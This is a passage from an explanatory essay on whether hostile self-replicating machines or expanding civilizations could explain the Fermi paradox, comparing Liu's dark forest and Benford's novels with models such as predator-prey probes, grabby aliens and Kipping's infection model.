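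Dam shows that being seen can protect an attacker, and does not conclude that restraint is best. Suppose a strike reveals the attacker to a weak enemy, who immediately fires at it. A stronger enemy with only one shot may then aim elsewhere, because the attacker might already be dead when the shot arrives.

If everyone is safer once a dangerous neighbor is gone, each hunter would also rather have somebody else take the risk of attacking. Economists call this the volunteer's dilemma, and *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) applies it to Liu's universe, as Dam notes. Karim Jebari and Andrea Asker, whose 2024 paper Dam also discusses, argue that finding one neighbor suggests that there are many more, and that something keeps them from attacking. If both sides see this, neither has to attack.

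### Hiding a living planet

Hiding may matter more for civilizations that travel at very nearly the speed of light. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) points out that their clocks run slowly, so a harmless species elsewhere could become dangerous in what seems to them a very short time. They also can't dodge, because a ship at that speed that accelerates at ten meters per second squared moves sideways by less than 50,000 kilometers in a year of galactic time. An enemy who knew its course could intercept it. The paper argues that these travelers therefore have a strong motive to hide or to send out berserkers. Nicoll found a similar motive in Benford's first novel.

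A planet is harder to hide than a ship. Earth's air has contained oxygen for more than two billion years, and an alien astronomer with a good enough telescope could detect it and suspect life. Humans have used radio for little more than a century. A hunter that took the technological explosion seriously would attack planets with life as soon as it found them, because by the time it detected radio signals it might be too late.

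Nobody seems to have attacked Earth. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) calls it odd that, if technological civilizations have been common, life here has evolved for billions of years without obvious interference. The paper favors the zoo hypothesis and accepts only one alternative, that such civilizations have always been rare.

Liu's defenders could answer that there are too many living planets to attack, and that every shot risks giving the hunter away. That is reasonable, but it means the hunters have to wait for signs of technology, which gives a young civilization some time to grow before the first shot arrives. The technological explosion was supposed to make that delay too dangerous. Technology is also hard to conceal completely. Dam points out that anything a civilization could use in an attack takes up space and can't be absolutely cold, so others can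 detect it in principle.

### Comparison with the novels

| | Deadly probes | Dark forest | Benford's novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who kills | Self-replicating probes | Any civilization that finds another | Machines that have outlived their makers |
| Why | Their makers were hostile, or a copying error changed them | Fear of what the other side may do or become | To stop possible rivals, and later to keep planets and resources for themselves |
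| What triggers an attack | Radio signals, or the arrival of a sweeping probe | Discovery of another civilization's position | Advanced technology for the Watchers, mainly competition for the Mechs |
| Who survives | The probes, and species that have not yet discovered radio | Civilizations that hide well | The machines, and organic beings that they overlook or tolerate |

*Across the Sea of Suns* combines parts of both arguments. The Watchers play roughly the same role as Brin's probes, and their victims survive by hiding, as Liu's civilizations do. But the nomads and the people under the ice had been in contact before the machines came, and neither had destroyed the other. Organic species in the saga can be allies against a common enemy, a risk they could not take in Liu's forest.

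Benford came closer to the dark forest in "Dark Sanctuary", which appeared 29 years before Liu's novel. The story includes the idea of hiding but not the idea of striking first.

Liu's hunters are silent because they are afraid, and Brin's probes could lie dormant between attacks. Benford's Mechs have cities, wars and industry near the galactic center, and little reason to hide them. Benford therefore has more trouble than Brin or Liu explaining why we don't see the killers themselves.

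## Models and observations: could hostile machines explain what we see?

Earth's survival is the most obvious evidence against hostile machines. The strength of this evidence depends on where the machines are and what provokes them.

### Earth's survival

Suppose a machine attacks when it detects radio. If it waits D light-years away and travels at a fraction v of light speed, our signal takes D years to reach it, and the machine takes another D/v years to reach us. It therefore arrives D + D/v years after we transmit. At a tenth of light speed, a machine ten light-years away would arrive after 110 years, and one 50 light-years away after 550. A machine already orbiting Earth would need almost no time.

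If our signals have been detectable for 100 years, a machine travelling at a tenth of light speed could have reached us by now only from within about nine light-years, a region that contains Sirius and a handful of other stars. Our survival is therefore almost no evidence about killers with distant bases. It is strong evidence against a working Watcher above the Earth, which is why Benford needs Earth's Watcher to have been destroyed. It is also evidence against Brin's probes, because they replicate themselves to reach every civilization, and one should have been near every star, including ours, long before anyone here built a transmitter.

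Machines based far from their targets would be bad at keeping the galaxy silent. If they take 550 years to arrive, each victim broadcasts for 550 years, and its signals keep crossing the galaxy after it is destroyed. If a new civilization appeared somewhere in the galaxy every thousand years, at least one of these signals would be passing the Earth about 42 percent of the time. Some victims might also launch starships before the machines arrive.

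Machines that attack life itself, like Saberhagen's Berserkers, have had far longer to find us. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, calculates that travelers at a tenth of light speed could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed.

Observers can exist only on planets that have escaped destruction, which creates a selection effect. If machines had sterilized 999 of every 1,000 living planets before intelligence evolved, observers on the last one would still look back on billions of undisturbed years. The Earth's long history is therefore weak evidence that living planets are safe. Our survival in the century since radio is better evidence, because we already existed when that period began. It counts even though we could not have observed our own destruction, just as a prisoner who survives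 a firing squad has reason to suspect that the soldiers missed on purpose. The selection effect also does not hide what happens to others, such as a distant signal that suddenly stops.

A machine within range might also hold its fire to avoid revealing itself, as in the dark forest. Sandberg and Armstrong (2013) applied game theory to the deadly probes scenario in *Hunters in the dark*, a poster for the Royal Astronomical Society's National Astronomy Meeting.

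### Probes that eat each other

Perhaps there are no machines here because they have destroyed one another. A probe needs refined metal to copy itself, and another probe is a convenient source of it. If a copying error made some probes treat others as raw material, these predators might keep the number of probes down.

Biologists model predator and prey populations with the Lotka–Volterra equations, in which foxes multiply by eating rabbits and starve when the rabbits run out. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, applied these equations to a simulated network of 500 stars, with probes moving between neighboring stars. The populations tended to rise and fall in cycles of about nine million years. In many runs they then stabilized with plenty of prey surviving, so Forgan rejected predation as an answer to the Fermi paradox.

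Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, thought Forgan's predators were too much like foxes. A probe that eats other probes can presumably still mine an asteroid. If x is the number of original probes and y the number of predators, their equations are:

dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

The original probes copy themselves at rate α, lose βxy to predators, and mutate into predators at a small rate B. The predators gain δxy from consuming probes, break down at rate γ, and build copies from raw materials at rate A. Forgan's model had no term for raw materials. Chen and colleagues assume that A is greater than γ, so predators multiply even without prey.

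This assumption determines the outcome. In their example, α = 1, β = 0.5, γ = 0.2, δ = 0.1, A = 0.95 and B = 0.01. The original probes decline whenever y exceeds (α − B)/β, which is 1.98 in the model's arbitrary units. The predators grow at a rate of at least A − γ, or 0.75, so they eventually pass that level and keep increasing. The original probes die out, and the predators spread about as fast as the originals would have. The model returns to cycles or a steady balance only if the predators depend on the original probes for food.

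Nobody knows what these rates are. An outside commentator in Cosmos' *Are self-replicating extraterrestrial spy probes eating each other?* doubted that anyone could ever measure the rates in Forgan's model. This uncertainty matters less for Chen and colleagues, whose result holds for any values as long as both kinds of probe can sustain themselves on raw materials.

Mutation would therefore change which machines fill the galaxy but would not empty it of machines. That fits Benford's food chain of machines, but it does not show that they would kill civilizations, because the equations do not include any. A predator in the model benefits from an attack by eating its victim, while a probe that bombs a planet gains nothing unless it uses the material.

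### Copying errors

The copies might instead stop working before they get here. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, borrows this idea from cell biology. Ribosomes, the structures that make a cell's proteins, also make the proteins for new ribosomes, so a faulty ribosome can produce worse ones. If their accuracy is below a certain level, the faults build up until the cell can no longer make proteins, which is called an error catastrophe. A probe's factory has the same problem even if its software is perfect, because slightly misshapen tools make less accurate ones.

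In Kowald's toy model, a probe of generation n works at a fraction S = qⁿ of the original's quality and needs 425/(S − 0.1) years to build the next generation. Kowald sets q at 0.95, so quality falls five percent with each generation. The first copy takes 500 years, and replication stops after about 45 generations, when S has fallen to 0.1. If the stars are five light-years apart and the probes travel at a hundredth of light speed, they cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000, but never get past 225 light-years.

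Good engineers could avoid this, as living cells do, but Kowald argues that they would not bother. Precision would make a probe larger and slower to copy, and makers who live a few thousand years at most would have little use for news from stars that their probes take 40,000 years to reach.

But the distance depends heavily on q. If each generation loses 0.01 percent instead of five percent, the same formula allows about 23,000 generations, enough to cross the galaxy. A builder who wanted to eliminate every rival would have good reason to aim for that precision, and one such builder is enough. Kowald also treats all probes of a generation as equally good, which leaves no variation for natural selection to act on. In Benford's galaxy, the lines that happened to copy themselves well would outlast the others.

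### Grabby aliens

Machines could keep new civilizations from appearing without attacking anyone. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes "grabby" civilizations, which expand fast, visibly change the space they hold and prevent new civilizations from arising there.

The model by Hanson and colleagues starts from a puzzle about timing. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed that intelligence depends on a few hard steps, each of which would on average take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps by time t grows as t to the power n. With six steps, a planet that lasts twice as long has 64 times the chance. Most stars will outlive the Sun, and some will last about two thousand times as long, so most intelligent life should appear on their planets in the distant future.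 Hanson's team calculates that more than 99 percent of advanced life should appear after us, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

Their explanation is a deadline. Grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, and after that nobody new can appear, so anyone who finds an empty sky has to come early. The model has three parameters:

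- **The power n** sets how steeply the birth rate of grabby civilizations rises with time. If e hard steps fell within the Earth's habitable period of about 5.4 billion years, the average gap between them should be 5.4/(e + 1) billion years. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which gives e = 12.5, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which gives e = 3.9. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle value for n and consider anything from three to twelve plausible.
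- **The time constant** sets how common such births are. Humans might found a grabby civilization within ten million years, so the model treats today's date as a random draw from the dates at which such civilizations begin.
- **The speed of expansion** comes from the fact that we see none of them. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a civilization that starts a billion light-years away and spreads at a tenth of light speed would be visible for nine billion years before it arrived. At three quarters of light speed, the warning shrinks to about 330 million years. Fast expanders therefore leave few places from which anyone could watch them coming, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that they spread at more than half the speed of light.

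On these estimates, grabby civilizations already hold 40 to 50 percent of the universe. Each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet such a civilization in 200 million to two billion years. Grabby civilizations arise about once per million galaxies, which would fill a cube some 800 million light-years across at the model's galaxy density.

The model doesn't require grabby civilizations to be hostile. They could use planets where others would have evolved, much as the Mechs dry out Snowglade for their own comfort. But the model explains our empty sky by placing grabby civilizations far away, whereas Benford's machines got here long ago. If the Mechs were grabby, we would be living inside their territory and ought to notice.

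The hard steps may be the model's weakest part. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) argue that complex cells and animals may have appeared late because the Earth's surface could not support them earlier. Once conditions were right, these steps might have been fairly likely. If so, there is no longer a basis for the estimate of n, and humans look much less early, though Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved Carter's model.

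The conclusion also depends on how we should reason from our own existence. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* compares two rules. The self-indication assumption favors theories on which more observers like us exist. Under this rule, our future light cone, the region we could still affect, almost certainly contains many grabby civilizations. The self-sampling assumption treats us as a random pick from the observers who actually exist, however many there are. Under this rule, the probability that the region contains no grabby civilizations is about 85 percent, unless planets around long-lived stars can definitely support advanced life. Better telescopes may settle the question about planets, but we can't use them to choose between the rules.

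### How rare would the machines have to be?

In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), the astronomer David Kipping models an "infection", meaning anything that spreads from galaxy to galaxy and stops the places it reaches from producing observers like us. Self-replicating probes are one example, and they need not be hostile. The model leaves out the hard steps. Its three parameters are the rate λ at which a galaxy starts an infection, the speed u at which the infection spreads, and the earliest time an infection could begin.

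The share of galaxies that are infected is 1 − exp(−X), where X is the expected number of infections that have had time to reach a given galaxy. If the universe were not expanding, X would be

λT + (π/3)Nλu³T⁴

where T is the time since infections became possible and N is the number of galaxies per unit of volume. The first term covers infections that begin in the galaxy itself, and the second covers arrivals from elsewhere. The second grows very fast, because each infection covers a volume that increases with the cube of time while new ones keep starting. Kipping's full calculation includes the expansion of the universe, which slows the spread.

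If probes travel at a tenth of light speed and could first appear 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, one launch per million galaxies would have filled half the universe by now. If they could not appear until 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, it would take one launch per 240,000 galaxies. Near the speed of light, one launch per billion galaxies would be enough. A tenfold increase in the launch rate, λ, raises the filled share of the universe from 50 to 99.9 percent.

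These numbers are hard to reconcile with Benford's saga. If a civilization like the Mechs arose once in every galaxy and kept expanding, the rate would be a million times the one-per-million threshold, and machines would have filled practically the whole universe. We could exist in such a universe only because Watchers let life evolve until it builds advanced technology. Kipping's model does not cover that case, because it defines an infected region as one that produces no observers like us.

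Kipping also considers what our existence implies. Under the self-sampling assumption, it implies very little, because observers always find themselves in an empty patch, however small. The self-indication assumption favors a universe with many civilizations, but not one so full of infections that few observers remain. If infections increase in proportion to civilizations, the number of observers is greatest when about 63 percent of the universe is infected. Without infections, the same assumption would favor a crowded universe, which the Great Silence seems to contradict. Kipping takes this as tacit support for infections, but warns that something else might be removing the observers. This argument comes closer to Benford's conclusion than any other recent work, but it depends on the self-indication assumption, which is disputed.

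### Quiet machines

Hanson's grabby civilizations are easy to see, but Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, argues in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) that successful expansion would be hard to see. He considers civilizations whose artificial intelligence can run and extend an industry in space without much help from its makers. For them, sending probes to other stars would take little energy. A ten-kilogram probe at a hundredth of light speed carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly the sunlight that falls on a square kilometer near the Earth's orbit in nine hours. At one launch a year, a civilization could send a probe to each of the 10,000 or so systems within 100 light-years in 10,000 years. If some probes then built a few more, they could spread across the galaxy in about ten million years.

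A civilization would send probes as insurance. If p is the chance that a disaster destroys a civilization with no backup elsewhere, V the value it places on survival and c the cost of the probes, sending them makes sense when pV is greater than c. Ivliev expects the probes to be small, dormant most of the time and careful around living planets. An empty sky would then be weaker evidence against expansion than Hanson and colleagues assume.

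Ivliev nevertheless concludes that no old civilization with this kind of industry arose close enough to reach us. This is in tension with the rest of his argument, because the quieter the probes are, the less we can infer from not finding them. He allows that they may be here but too faint to detect, though he prefers the simpler explanation because it does not require every civilization to practice the same restraint.

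Quiet machines would solve one of Benford's problems, but only for the Watchers. Ivliev's probes stay quiet because an artificial intelligence limits their copying and their makers can shut them down, whereas the Mechs evolved without such controls.

### What searches have covered

According to Ivliev, astronomers in the G-HAT survey searched infrared data from the WISE space telescope for galaxies in which a civilization had turned much of the starlight into waste heat, and found no obvious case. The survey would probably have missed the Mechs in another galaxy. Benford expected the black hole's disk to produce as much power as 1.5 billion suns, and even if the Mechs captured all of it, that would be only a few percent of the light of a large galaxy.

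The dimness of our own galaxy's center is a bigger problem for Benford. If machines there absorbed all that power and released it as heat, the innermost fifteen light-years would, by his own estimate, be about 150 times brighter than they are, unless the machines stored the energy or beamed it elsewhere. A weak accretion disk is a simpler explanation for the dimness.

*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) recommends looking for grabby civilizations in very distant regions instead of around nearby stars, since we can only exist where their expansion has not yet arrived. Radio searches have covered so little of the possible range that most people who conduct them are not puzzled by the silence, according to Mills and colleagues.

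The search for objects in the solar system has barely started. Vidal and colleagues list the sharpest maps available. The Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed the Moon at half a meter per pixel, sharp enough to show the astronauts' tracks at the Apollo landing sites. Maps of Mars have a resolution of one meter for about one percent of the surface and 100 meters for the whole planet. The resolution is 250 meters for Mercury, a kilometer for Venus and about ten kilometers for the moons of Uranus. A small dormant probe could sit undetected on any of these worlds except perhaps the Moon.

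Benford put his alien wreck on the Moon, where a sizeable exposed wreck should show up in the orbiter's pictures. Computers have picked out the Apollo 15 landing site in them, but nobody has searched the whole collection systematically. Evidence on Earth would be harder to find. If a Watcher had destroyed an earlier technological species here more than about four million years ago, erosion and the movement of the crust would probably have removed the traces.

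An orbiting Watcher would now be hard to distinguish from human satellites and debris, so the astronomer Beatriz Villarroel and her colleagues searched photographs that the Palomar Observatory took before Sputnik's launch in 1957. On a plate from April 12, 1950, they found nine points of light that do not appear on a plate taken half an hour earlier. They later reported that such flashes are rarer inside the Earth's shadow, as expected if they were sunlight reflected off objects in orbit. Other astronomers suspect flaws in the photographic emulsion, and a 2026 reanalysis by Watters and colleagues disputes the shadow result.
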